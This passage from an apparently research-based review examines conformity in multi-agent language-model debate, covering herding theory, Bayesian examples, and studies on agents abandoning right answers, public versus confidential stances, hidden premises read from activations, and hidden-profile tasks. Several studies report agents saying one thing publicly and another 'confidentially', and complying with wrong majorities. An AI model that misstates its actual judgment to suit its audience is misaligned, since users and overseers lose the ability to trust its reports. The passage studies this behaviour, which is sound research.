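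Bikhchandani and colleagues compare a queue in which people see only earlier choices with one in which they also see the earlier signals. In the second queue, a long enough run of contrary signals will change what later people choose. Agents that speak in turn and report only their answers are like the first queue. In the standard debate, where all the agents answer at once, the round-0 answers are comparable to signals because the agents have not yet influenced one another. Agents lose that information if they later see only the latest replies, because they cannot tell that five matching answers came from a three-to-two split.

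### When three dissenters count as one

The models in these theories give other people's choices their proper weight. To see what that weight is for an agent in a debate, take a yes-or-no question on which each agent is right 70 per cent of the time. One agent has answered yes and its three peers have all answered no, independently of one another. Either the agent is right and all three peers are wrong, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3³ = 0.0189, or the agent is wrong and all three are right, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7³ = 0.1029. The probability that its own answer is right is therefore

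$$\frac{0.0189}{0.0189 + 0.1029} \approx 0.16$$

An agent that adopts the majority's answer will be right about 84 per cent of the time. Conformity is a good use of evidence in this situation, and an agent that always kept its own answer would do far worse.

If the three peers are perfect copies that always give the same answer, their three noes carry no more information than one. The two possibilities are then equally likely (0.7 × 0.3 and 0.3 × 0.7), so the agent's own answer is right with probability 0.5.

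Most groups fall between these cases. In a simple model of such a group, the peers all give the same answer on a share $c$ of questions and answer independently on the rest.

| Share of questions on which the three peers answer as one | Probability that the lone agent is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

A modest correlation between peers' answers makes a majority much weaker evidence that its answer is correct. Three independent peers are seldom all wrong together, so when three peers agree on a wrong answer, it is usually because they were not independent.

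Copying among equally able agents can make a majority useless as evidence, but it never raises the probability that the lone agent is right above one half. The lone agent is more likely to be right than the majority only if it is more reliable than its peers or has checked something that they have not. Even an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time should sometimes give way to three peers that are each right 70 per cent of the time. If the peers are independent, the agent's answer is right with probability 0.41 and it should give way. If they are copies of one another, the probability is 0.79 and it should keep its answer. The prompt looks the same in both cases, showing three peers answering no.

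In a group built from one model, the doubting agent is also a copy of that model. The copies disagree because their replies vary at random, so a majority among them mainly shows which answer the model gives most often to that question. If the model gets a question right only 30 per cent of the time, adding copies makes the majority less accurate. A vote of three is right 22 per cent of the time and a vote of eleven 8 per cent. A model with a good average score can have many such questions, and its copies tend to split on them. On the questions that divided the five copies of GPT-4o, well under half of the first answers were right, so the 70 per cent in the example would have been far too high.

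### Wrong majorities in a logic puzzle

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, agents solve puzzles by working out each player's role from the players' statements. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The usual team had three agents running on different models, such as GPT-5-nano, Qwen-Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the researchers ran 100 puzzles for each arrangement. Because the agents debate one player at a time, the researchers can record before each debate whether an agent is in the majority or the minority, and whether it is right.

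Agents that started in a correct majority were correct after the debate more than 97 per cent of the time with every model. For agents that started in a wrong majority, the rate was 34.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0 per cent with GPT-5-mini and 3.6 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

That last figure describes agents that were wrong to begin with and had at least one wrong colleague, although He and colleagues cite it as a sign that agents abandon correct judgments and conform to the majority. The study that reported it sorts every starting position into majority, minority or no majority, so the figure must include cases in which the whole team was wrong. The figure shows how persistent a wrong majority is, especially among weak models. The same study reports that agents kept a correct minority position more readily than they corrected a mistaken one.

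Reversals of a wrong majority were rare, but they contributed more to the final score than any other kind of change, and their contribution grew with the number of players. This is partly because the team decides its answer for each player by majority vote, so only a change of majority can correct a wrong answer. In a regression over 745 games that held the quality of the first answers constant, teams that started without a clear majority correctly identified about 8.5 percentage points more of the players than teams that started with one. This may be because doubtful agents have no majority to join on a team without one, though the regression can't establish that.

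Unlike the GPT-4o experiment, this study found large gains overall. The share of four-player puzzles that the teams solved completely rose from 17.3 per cent before the debate to 69.3 per cent after it, and the share of eight-player puzzles rose from 3.3 to 36.0 per cent. These gains are relative to the teams' own first proposals, and every agent rewrote its complete solution after each player's debate, so some of the gain may come from working through the puzzle many more times. Agents can also check a peer's claim for contradictions in a puzzle of this kind, which they can rarely do with questions of fact.

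The researchers had another model, DeepSeek-R1, grade the reasoning behind the agents' choices. Agents that followed sound reasoning ended up right in more than 90 per cent of cases, and most of the others in fewer than 55 per cent. However, the link between good reasoning and right answers was partly built into the grades, because the grader's instructions included the correct solution and tied high marks to behaving correctly. The results therefore don't prove that good arguments can beat majorities.

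### Right answers given up during debate

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested whether debate moves agents from right answers to wrong ones. It used ten groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, some made up of copies of one model and others mixed. Each group answered 100 random questions from each of CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), five times over, and then debated for two rounds. The paper compares a majority vote on the first answers with a majority vote after the debate, which is the right comparison for judging what the discussion added.

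| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral-7B | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy, measured as the percentage of right answers, was lower after debate than before it in 21 of the 30 comparisons, which covered ten groups on three test sets. On CommonSenseQA it fell in every group, by 3.4 points on average. The average loss on MMLU was the same, although three groups improved. On GSM8K the average hardly changed. Many of the individual differences are no larger than their margins of error, which range from about one to four points, so the pattern across groups is more reliable than any single comparison. The group made up of three copies of the strongest model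 barely changed.

More of the agents' changes went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Raw counts exaggerate the harm for a strong model, which has more right answers to lose, but the fall in the accuracy of the groups' votes does not depend on these counts. Agents with right answers were most likely to change them when neither peer agreed. Agents that kept a right answer in the first round were also less likely to keep it in the second. A majority cascade would produce this pattern, but Wynn and colleagues did not ask the agents to answer again alone, so an unknown share of the changes is instability that would have occurred without peer influence.

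The models were also told that they would receive a fixed payoff for every right answer and should maximise their total. They gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. If they had been sacrificing accuracy to reach agreement, a reward for accuracy should have helped. The result better fits the explanation that the agents could not tell which answer was right, though a promised payoff may also have little effect on a model.

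Voting can discard correct answers even before the agents debate. GPT-4o-mini alone answered 82.6 per cent of the MMLU questions correctly, but a vote between one GPT-4o-mini and two copies of a weaker model scored only 65.0 or 65.8 per cent, depending on the weaker model. In these groups the strong agent is often a correct minority of one, and it is outvoted even if it keeps its answer. Debate then raised one group's accuracy to 68.0 per cent and lowered the other's to 58.8 per cent.

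With two agents there is no majority, but a similar loss can occur. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models look for mistakes in another model's work. Pairs that sought consensus beat both of their members when the two were about equally good. When one was stronger, the pair scored close to the members' average, and the stronger agent gave up correct judgments to agree with the weaker one. Chen and colleagues calculate that perfect pooling of two models' first answers would have removed 18 to 77 per cent of the better model's errors. This is an upper limit, because the task has only two possible answers, so one model must be right whenever the two disagree, and perfect pooling assumes that the pair always picks the right one.

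### Telling when the outvoted answer is right

He and colleagues tried to find out which. Their three agents were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and they debated 1,754 questions from six test sets for two rounds. The final votes came out as follows:

| Final vote | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No two-to-one split | 1,068 | 60.9% |
| Two-to-one split, majority counted as right | 511 | 29.1% |
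| Two-to-one split, minority right | 175 | 10.0% |

He and colleagues stress that majority voting suppresses a right answer in one split out of four, or one question in ten. But the majority was right in about three splits out of four, or 29 per cent of all questions (perhaps slightly fewer, because both sides can be wrong on a multiple-choice question). The other 61 per cent of questions had no lone dissenter. Always siding with the minority would have lowered accuracy by 19 points. The proportions also vary a good deal by benchmark. The minority was right in 47 per cent of the splits on CommonSenseQA, where the majority was hardly better than a coin toss, and in 14 per cent on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to.

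He and colleagues blame the suppressed answers on correlated errors, but independent agents could also produce a correct minority in one split in four. If three independent agents are each right 75 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, a two-to-one majority is wrong 25 per cent of the time, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave one. Correlation shows up more clearly on questions that no agent gets right. Three such agents would all be wrong on fewer than 2 per cent of questions. In this experiment, the majority and any lone dissenter were all wrong on 15.7 per cent, so overturning the majority could not have corrected those answers. Some of the excess must come from the multiple-choice format and the two rounds of discussion.

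The absolute shares deserve some caution. The majority vote was right on only 70.8 per cent of the GSM8K questions and 54.9 per cent of the CommonSenseQA questions. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini, one of the three agents that voted, scored 93.2 and 74.8 per cent alone on random samples of the same tests. Either He and colleagues' questions were unusually hard or something in their procedure lowered accuracy. In both cases, ordinary questions would probably produce fewer splits.

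Their detector, Minority Sentinel, works only on the two-to-one splits. It describes each debate by 22 features, which LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, uses to estimate the probability that the minority is right. Ten features record how often the agents changed position, whether the minority held its answer throughout, whether each side brought in new arguments and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received. Four describe the votes. For the last eight, GPT-4o reads the debate without being given the correct answer and grades both sides' reasoning, noting for instance whether any agent switched without giving a substantive reason. The trees relied most on endorsements. When the majority's reasoning received hardly more of them than the minority's, that was a sign that the majority might be wrong.

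The detector overturned 48 majorities, 39 rightly and 9 wrongly. This recovered 22 per cent of the 175 suppressed answers and raised accuracy by 1.71 points, from 74.3 to about 76 per cent. All 11 of its reversals on GSM8K were right, presumably because arithmetic slips are easy to point out. It made only one reversal on WinoGrande. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided instead, it recovered 70 suppressed answers but overturned 94 correct ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters.

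The gain is probably smaller than it looks, because He and colleagues chose the confidence threshold for a reversal separately for each test set, using the value that worked best on the same questions they then reported. They acknowledge the risk, since one test set had only 33 splits. With the best single threshold for all six sets, the gain was 1.08 points, or 19 questions.

He and colleagues found the question ambiguous in three of the nine wrong reversals. In the other six, a mistaken minority behaved like a correct one, holding its position and offering arguments that seemed independent. GPT-4o-mini was the favoured minority in six of the nine reversals. Its assigned role was a rigorous auditor who resists conformity, so its persistence may have reflected the instruction more than insight into the question.

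The count of 175 includes only dissenters that still held the right answer after two rounds. If a lone correct agent had already switched to the others' answer, the vote was unanimous, and the detector does not examine unanimous votes. This may happen often, since nearly all lone correct agents in the GPT-4o experiment switched after reading their peers' reasoning.

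## Agreeing in public while judging otherwise in private

A dissenter that joins the majority may have changed its mind or only what it says. In social psychology, *public compliance* means stating the group's position without accepting it, as some of Asch's students did to avoid spoiling the results. *Private acceptance* means coming to believe the position, as other students did when they concluded that the group was right. The transcript looks the same in both cases, but a secret ballot might reveal the difference. If the two F agents only complied when they switched to B, a secret ballot would show the original three-to-two split. If they accepted B, the secret ballot would be unanimous, like the open vote.

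In *pluralistic ignorance*, most members of a group privately reject a position but go along with it because each wrongly thinks that the others privately agree. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) gives the example of college students who overestimated how comfortable their fellow students were with alcohol, which sustained a drinking culture that many of them disliked. People can also comply without pluralistic ignorance, as when employees all praise a plan because they fear the manager but know that their colleagues dislike it too.

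### What "private" can mean for a model

A language model carries nothing from one reply to the next except its fixed parameters and the text in the next prompt, so researchers have to construct its private view. Most do so with a separate call whose output no other agent sees. The model answers in isolation if that call leaves out the discussion, but its answer may be quite different if the call includes what its peers said. Other researchers look for evidence of a private view in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

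In another design, the private and public questions differ only in their stated audience. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), two copies of one model discussed a decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript, for five rounds. At each turn an agent answered twice from the same history, once in a reply that the prompt described as confidential and once in public. With no added pressure, the first speaker's two stances differed about 3 per cent of the time. When the prompt gave that agent something to lose by visibly disagreeing, such as the other agent's support, they differed about 40 per cent of the time on average. Across the ten models, this rate ranged from about 9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to over 90 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

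Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues rightly do not claim that the off-the-record replies reveal beliefs. The word "confidential" is itself a cue, like the sentence about named ballots in the banana-or-apple test, and a model may produce a reply that suits a confidential setting just as it produces one that suits a meeting. The experiment shows that the audience named in the prompt changes the answer, but it does not show which answer, if either, is the model's own.

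### Asking again after the discussion

Baltaji and colleagues made an early attempt to separate compliance from acceptance, using GPT-3.5-Turbo. They gave agents different nationalities, put them in groups of five and asked them survey questions about international relations, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. Each agent answered privately before and after a group discussion. Among agents that entered a debate as the only dissenter against four, 47 per cent gave their original opinion again afterwards, although in about 43 per cent of cases they had stated a different one during the debate. Changing an opinion in the debate and then returning to the original looks like compliance. The other 53 per cent changed their private answer, and about half of them moved to the group's.

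Some of these changes had little to do with disagreement. In groups whose five members all started with the same opinion, 29 per cent of the agents still gave a different private answer after the debate. Across all the debates, 16 per cent of the final private answers matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything any agent had said. In the published example, only the second private question asks the agent to "think step by step", which could change some answers by itself.

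Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found that agents gave a false answer privately more often than they endorsed it publicly. This is the reverse of compliance, in which private answers are better than public ones when the group is wrong. Ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, with up to three of them instructed to argue for the same false answer. After every round, each of the other agents answered the question in a separate call that included the last five rounds of discussion. With three adversaries, averaged over six models, the other agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6 per cent of their turns but endorsed it in only 19.7 per cent of their messages. In one conversation about the birthplace of the painter Jan van de Cappelle (Amsterdam), an agent privately answered "Orchies" both before and after a round in which its public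 message only asked why the accounts differed.

Part of this gap comes from the measurement. Agents have to answer the private question, while in chat they can ask a question or change the subject. The private question also asked for an answer based on the agent's knowledge and the discussion, so agents might have reported what others had said. When Huang and colleagues went back to the same points in the conversations and asked the agents for their own view, the agents kept 86 per cent of their false answers, so reporting explains only a little of the effect.

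In these experiments, the useful private answers were the ones that agents gave before they read anything from their peers. A screening model often answered the questions correctly, and before the discussion only 0.2 per cent of the agents gave the false answer. After 16 rounds, 60.5 per cent gave it with three adversaries and 44.8 per cent with one. A secret ballot at that point would have recorded those false answers.

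### Misjudging what the others think

To test for pluralistic ignorance, YS formed groups of 20 agents, assigning 16 to oppose a policy and four to support it. Across 100 scenarios, the share of opponents who failed to speak against the policy ranged from 64 per cent (GPT-4o-mini) to 94 per cent (Kimi-K2.7) among the eight models tested. YS had instructed the opponents to fit in, and used a keyword count that scored neutral remarks as conforming. When YS removed both the instruction to fit in and the statement that others supported the policy, the rates still ranged from 52 to 92 per cent.

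YS counts a group as pluralistically ignorant if more than half of its opponents conform. This criterion does not test whether opponents misjudge the others' views, which YS measured separately in three models by asking opponents what share of the group privately opposed the policy. The true share was 80 per cent. GPT-4o agents gave an average estimate of 49 per cent, and 58 per cent of them estimated that opponents were a minority, which fits the definition of pluralistic ignorance. GPT-4o-mini agents gave an average of 66 per cent, and only 15 per cent of them estimated that opponents were a minority. Most of the GPT-4o-mini agents that conformed therefore correctly estimated that most of the group opposed the policy. For Kimi-K2.7, YS reports an average estimate of 42 per cent but only 0.1 per cent of agents giving an estimate below 50, and these figures cannot both be right.

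If dissenters stay quiet because they are mistaken about what the others think, correcting the mistake should lead them to speak up. YS tested this by having one agent announce that an anonymous poll had found 80 per cent private opposition. In Llama 3.3 70B groups, open opposition then rose by more than 30 points in 36 per cent of scenarios, compared with 9 per cent when the agent only asked whether it was alone in its concerns. In GPT-4o groups, the announcement produced such a rise less often than the question did (25 per cent of scenarios against 48), and Kimi-K2.7 groups never responded to either.

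The agents in YS's study had opinions because the prompt assigned them. Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Consensus*, instead recorded what the models decided for themselves. Their benchmark, PHANTOM-BENCH, contains 480 cases from areas such as financial compliance and hiring. In each case the agent must proceed, block or send the matter for review, and one option is right according to the facts. In one case a bank's client wants to move five million dollars through newly created anonymous wallets and explains the route only vaguely, so the right decision is further review. Four copies of a model handle each case under five conditions:

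1. *Private*: each agent decides alone.
2. *Observed public*: each agent also reads scripted comments, attributed to other agents, that hint at a particular wrong option without naming it ("From a paperwork perspective, they have checked the boxes"). It then decides and estimates what the others privately believe.
3. *Informed*: each agent sees the comments and the decisions that the other three really made in private.
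4. *Neutral*: the comments contain only remarks such as that the evidence needs weighing.
5. *Explicit vote*: one line states that a majority supports the wrong option.

The main measure is the *collective rationality failure rate*. Let $S$ be the set of cases, and let $c_s^{priv}$ and $c_s^{pub}$ be the shares of the four agents that decide case $s$ correctly in the private and observed-public conditions. Then

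$$\mathrm{CRFR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[\,c_s^{priv} \ge 0.75 \ \text{and}\ c_s^{pub} \le 0.25\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when its conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A case therefore counts as a failure if at least three of the four agents were right alone and at most one was right after reading the comments. A majority vote would have been correct before the comments and could not have been correct after them. These are the results for six of the nine models:

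| Model | Right alone | Right after hints | Collective failures | Wrong about peers | Right once informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 77.1% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 66.0% | 9.8% | 66.6% | 78.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1% | 57.9% | 22.9% | 64.9% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 43.3% | 67.1% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 13.5% | 73.8% | 56.1% |
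| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 47.3% | 55.6% | 77.1% |

The hints lowered every model's accuracy, by 47.8 points in the worst case. In a content-moderation case, all four Qwen2.5-32B agents had privately chosen review, but they switched to proceeding and estimated that the others privately favoured proceeding. With neutral comments, accuracy stayed within five points of the private level for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which fell to 57.2 per cent and so seems to lose accuracy when it reads any comments. For the three Gemini models, hints lowered accuracy at least as much as an outright statement that the majority supported the wrong option.

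It is harder to show that the agents went along because they misjudged one another. The experimenters wrote the comments to suggest a wrong option, then compared each agent's beliefs about its peers with the private decisions of agents that had not written those comments. An agent that read the comments accurately would therefore be marked wrong about its peers. Qwen2.5-7B made the fewest errors about its peers and lost the most accuracy. Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish from their averages whether such errors drive the changed decisions.

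The prompt also does little to make the decision public, since only the name of the answer field suggests that anyone will see it. The comments discuss the facts of the case, so an agent that changes its decision may have been persuaded by them. PHANTOM-BENCH gives good evidence that vague remarks from peers can lead a group that was correct to a wrong decision, but much weaker evidence that the agents still privately disagree with that decision.

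Revealing the private decisions restored most of the lost accuracy in eight of the nine models. Among the agents that were right alone but wrong after the hints, 99.6 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's and 62.3 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's were right again after the reveal. The agents may have been conforming again, this time toward correct answers. In the eight models, accuracy after the reveal came within two points of the accuracy of the solitary decisions, as one would expect if each agent adopted the majority of the decisions it had just been shown. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose overall accuracy after the reveal was 56.1 per cent, lower than after the hints.

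### Reading a premise that nobody states

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examines a model's activations at the moment it states the majority's answer. The factual questions have two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Answering requires an intermediate fact, the *bridge* (Spain), which neither the question nor any agent mentions. The model first answers alone, and only the questions it gets right are kept. Three scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, which belongs to a different bridge (Italy), and the model answers again.

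A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates an internal state. To see what a state in the middle of the model contains, researchers convert it into scores for every word piece in the vocabulary. If $h_\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final state into word scores, the two methods are

$$\text{logit lens: } W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell) \qquad\quad \text{Jacobian lens: } W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell), \quad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

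The older logit lens treats the state at a middle layer $\ell$ as if it were the final state $h_L$. The Jacobian lens first multiplies it by $J_\ell$, the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on $h_L$, which better indicates what the model is about to output. The reading is the share of cases in which the bridge ranks among the top 100 word pieces, out of 128,000 or more, minus the same share for an unrelated control bridge. Ni and Zou fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data.

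In another test, they replaced the agent's first answer in the transcript with "(answer submitted)". The readings below come only from agents that gave in to their peers.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Reading | Gave in, first answer hidden | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
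| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

With the first answer visible, three of the four models still represented the bridge (something like "Spain") while answering "Rome". The logit lens gave readings of at most 0.06 for the same agents. With the first answer hidden, all four models represented the bridge, so they can work it out again from the question and don't need to read it back from their earlier reply.

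That is also why representing a premise is not the same as believing it. A question about the country of the Sagrada Familia tends to make any system that knows the fact represent Spain, whatever it then answers. The agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind their peers' answer, with readings of 0.40 and 0.16 in the two Qwen models and 0.21 in Gemma. If representing a premise meant believing it, these agents would on average have believed that the Sagrada Familia was in both countries.

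A low reading is just as hard to interpret. In a check on separate questions, a coordinator ordered every agent to state a specific wrong bridge whatever it believed. Nearly all of them obeyed, so their agreement was compliance by design, but the reading for the original bridge was only 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and between 0.00 and 0.04 for the other three models. Llama's reading of 0.03 in the main experiment therefore does not show that its agents had been persuaded.

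Ni and Zou also tested whether the model could still use the premise by pushing the internal state of agents that had given in towards the original bridge. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely reply in 41 per cent of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8 and 9 per cent for a control bridge. The push had no effect on Gemma or Llama. These tests were exploratory, and they picked the best strength afterwards, so the result for the larger Qwen model is weak.

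Ni and Zou report that several parts of the project failed. They first tried to read the agent's preferred letter on multiple-choice questions. To check the method, they had a coordinator dictate which letter to report. The reading ranked the agent's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases, so it could not detect even a disagreement known to exist. A planned extension to questions whose bridge is a person failed its preliminary checks and never ran. When copies of a model debated freely, a vote based on the answers that the Jacobian lens ranked highest was no more accurate in the first round than a vote on the stated answers (71 against 76 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B). This result matters for any plan to use hidden answers in panels that oversee other models. The method also works only for facts that a model can already put together, which were 3 to 9 per cent of those in the main collection.

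### An agent that cannot see its first answer

Suppose an agent answers F in round 0, but its later prompt omits that answer. It reads that its peers chose B, and it answers B. The experimenter records a flip, but it is not clear that the agent complied, since it could no longer see its earlier answer.

Compliance requires a private answer that differs from the public one at the same time. The answer F came from an earlier call with a different prompt, and nothing in the present call preserves it. One could test for compliance by giving the model the same prompt again and telling it that nobody will see the reply. If it answered F, it would have complied the first time, at least in the limited sense that a stated audience changes its answer, and if it answered B, it would have accepted the majority's view. Ni and Zou did not run this test, and their readings cannot replace it because the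 bridge can come from the question alone. The agents had answered correctly before the peers spoke, so the peers probably did change their answers, which makes this a likely case of conformity, but there is no evidence either way about private dissent.

Qwen3.5-4B seemed the most independent of the four models when it could see its first answer, giving in on 8 per cent of questions. When that answer was hidden, it gave in on 89 per cent of the same questions, which suggests that it had mostly been relying on the text of its answer and not on a firm view of the fact. Llama, by contrast, gave in less often when its answer was hidden. Debate procedures that show agents only the most recent turns can also remove an agent's first answer, so a conformity rate measured with the full history in view may be far from the rate in actual debates.

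## Groupthink and consensus reached too early

Compliance and acceptance both end a discussion, because nobody objects once every member states the same position. The psychologist Irving Janis studied committees that had stopped arguing too soon and called this failing *groupthink*. In his 1972 definition, which Aldag and Fuller quote in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), it occurs in a close-knit group when the members' "strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action".

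### Janis's account and how it fared

According to Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Janis began with four American decisions that ended badly (neglecting the defence of Pearl Harbor, advancing into North Korea, invading Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and escalating the war in Vietnam) and compared them with two that went well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

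He built a causal chain from these cases. The main condition is a cohesive group. Groupthink becomes likely if the group is also cut off from outsiders, has a leader who pushes a view, lacks methodical procedures and has like-minded members, or if its members are under stress and have lost confidence after recent failures. Eight symptoms follow: a feeling of invulnerability, explaining away warnings, belief in the group's own morality, stereotypes of opponents, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, pressure on dissenters, and members who shield the group from unwelcome information. The group then examines few alternatives, searches poorly for information, never reconsiders its first choice and makes no plans for failure, so its decision is likely to turn out badly.

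According to *The Psychologist*, Janis apparently thought experiments sterile and artificial. But he chose his cases knowing how they had ended, and almost any bad decision will show some of these defects. Later researchers tested the steps in his theory separately. Herek, Janis and Huth scored 19 international crises and found worse outcomes where the decision process had more defects. Tetlock and colleagues analysed ten cases in 1992 and found that striving for agreement was strongly linked to faulty organisation and procedure, but only weakly to cohesion and stress. In a 1977 experiment by Flowers, student teams whose leaders invited discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leaders pressed for their own choice. Whether the students already knew one another made no difference.

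Aldag and Fuller concluded that the groupthink model as a whole had no consistent empirical support. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counted 24 variables in the model, only a few of which experimenters had adequately tested in almost 40 years.

### Which parts could apply to agents

Several parts of the account of groupthink describe what members say or how the group is set up, so researchers can look for them in a transcript or a prompt.

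| Part of Janis's account | Possible counterpart among agents |
|---|---|
| Self-censorship | An agent holds a fact or a contrary answer and leaves it out of its messages |
| Illusion of unanimity | An agent overestimates how many of its peers agree |
| Few alternatives examined | The agents discuss fewer options than the task offers |
| Like-minded members | The agents are copies of one model |
| Insulation | The agents have no documents or tools to consult |
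| A leader who pushes a view | A moderator agent announces its answer before the others speak |

YS's policy experiment gave examples of the first two, since many opponents did not speak up and underestimated how many others agreed with them.

Loyalty, stress, wounded self-esteem and a leader's power over careers have no clear counterpart in language-model agents. An agent has no career to lose, and it usually has no past with its colleagues beyond the text in its prompt. A threat in the prompt may change an agent's answer, but that doesn't show that the agent is under stress. Leaving these factors out matters less than one might expect, since tests on people also gave little support to the roles of cohesion and stress.

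### A test without motives

It is hard to show that an agent strives for unanimity. It is easier to show that a group stopped too soon. Let $I_i$ be the information that member $i$ holds, $\hat y$ the answer on which the group settles, and $g(I)$ the answer that the same agents would most often give with all of the information $I$ in front of them. The consensus is *premature* if

$$g(I_1 \cup I_2 \cup \dots \cup I_N) \neq \hat y$$

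A group reaches consensus too early when it stops even though a member has information that would change the group's answer. A check that a member could have run, such as a calculation or a search, also counts as information.

This test does not depend on the number of rounds. A group that talks for 20 rounds while one member never mentions a decisive fact has still stopped too soon. If five copies of a model read the same question and all give the same wrong answer in round 0, their consensus is mistaken but not premature, because none of them has anything to add. If a lone agent explains its right answer in full and then gives way, the group has suppressed a right answer, but its consensus is not premature either, because the others had already seen everything the agent knew.

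### Hidden profiles

Psychologists deliberately create this last situation with the *hidden-profile task*, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. All group members share some facts that favour a wrong option, and each member also holds facts that the others lack. The group can identify the right option only by combining these private facts, and nobody knows which facts are private.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They can go to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that the school on North Hill lacks privacy. Each of them also knows one more thing:

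1. The river is just below the bridge.
2. A dam upstream is about to release water.
3. A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
4. A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two leaders can work out together that the bridge is about to flood, and the last two can work out that fire blocks the tunnel, so North Hill is the only option left. If the fourth leader says nothing, the other three will rule out the bridge and have good reason to choose the tunnel.

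Probability explains part of the difficulty. Suppose each of four members mentions any fact it knows with probability 0.3. The chance that at least one of them mentions a given shared fact is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. The chance that a given private fact is mentioned is 30 per cent, and the chance that all four private facts are mentioned is below 1 per cent. Members therefore mostly hear what they already knew. Even if each member mentions nine facts in ten, all four private facts are mentioned only 66 per cent of the time, and in a group of seven with seven private facts, all seven are mentioned 48 per cent of the time.

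### Groups against one agent that knows everything

Li and colleagues' benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 such tasks. They wrote three, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more, of which they kept 57. A task qualified if GPT-4.1 agents solved it at least 80 per cent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time with only their own share. They then ran 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families ten times per task.

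After discussion, the agents in these groups chose the right option 30.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent that had all the facts. So in at least half of the cases (80.7 − 30.1 = 50.6 per cent), the group had enough information for a right answer, but the agent did not give it. The group figures count individual final votes, so they include groups that never reached agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1 per cent in groups and about 98 per cent alone with all the facts. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the widest gap, 75 percentage points, and discussion did not help GPT-5-Nano. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results may not hold for those of late 2026.

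People have the same problem, though less severely. On the three handwritten tasks, participants in groups of four were right 12.5 per cent of the time before a 15-minute chat and 38.5 per cent after it. People who had all the facts were right 60.4 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 went from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent, and scored 73.3 per cent with all the facts.

The size of the failure depends partly on the instructions. Li and colleagues told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences and did not tell them that their information differed. An agent with eight facts therefore had to choose which to mention without knowing that any were new to the others. When told that their information differed, GPT-4.1 groups scored 36.7 per cent on the three handwritten tasks, and when asked to share everything, they scored 46.7 per cent.

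Accuracy also fell as groups grew, from 51.4 per cent with three GPT-4.1 agents to 2.3 per cent with seven. But each group size had its own set of tasks, and the set for seven agents had only five. Larger groups also had more facts to uncover, because the method for generating tasks gives every member a fact that the group needs.

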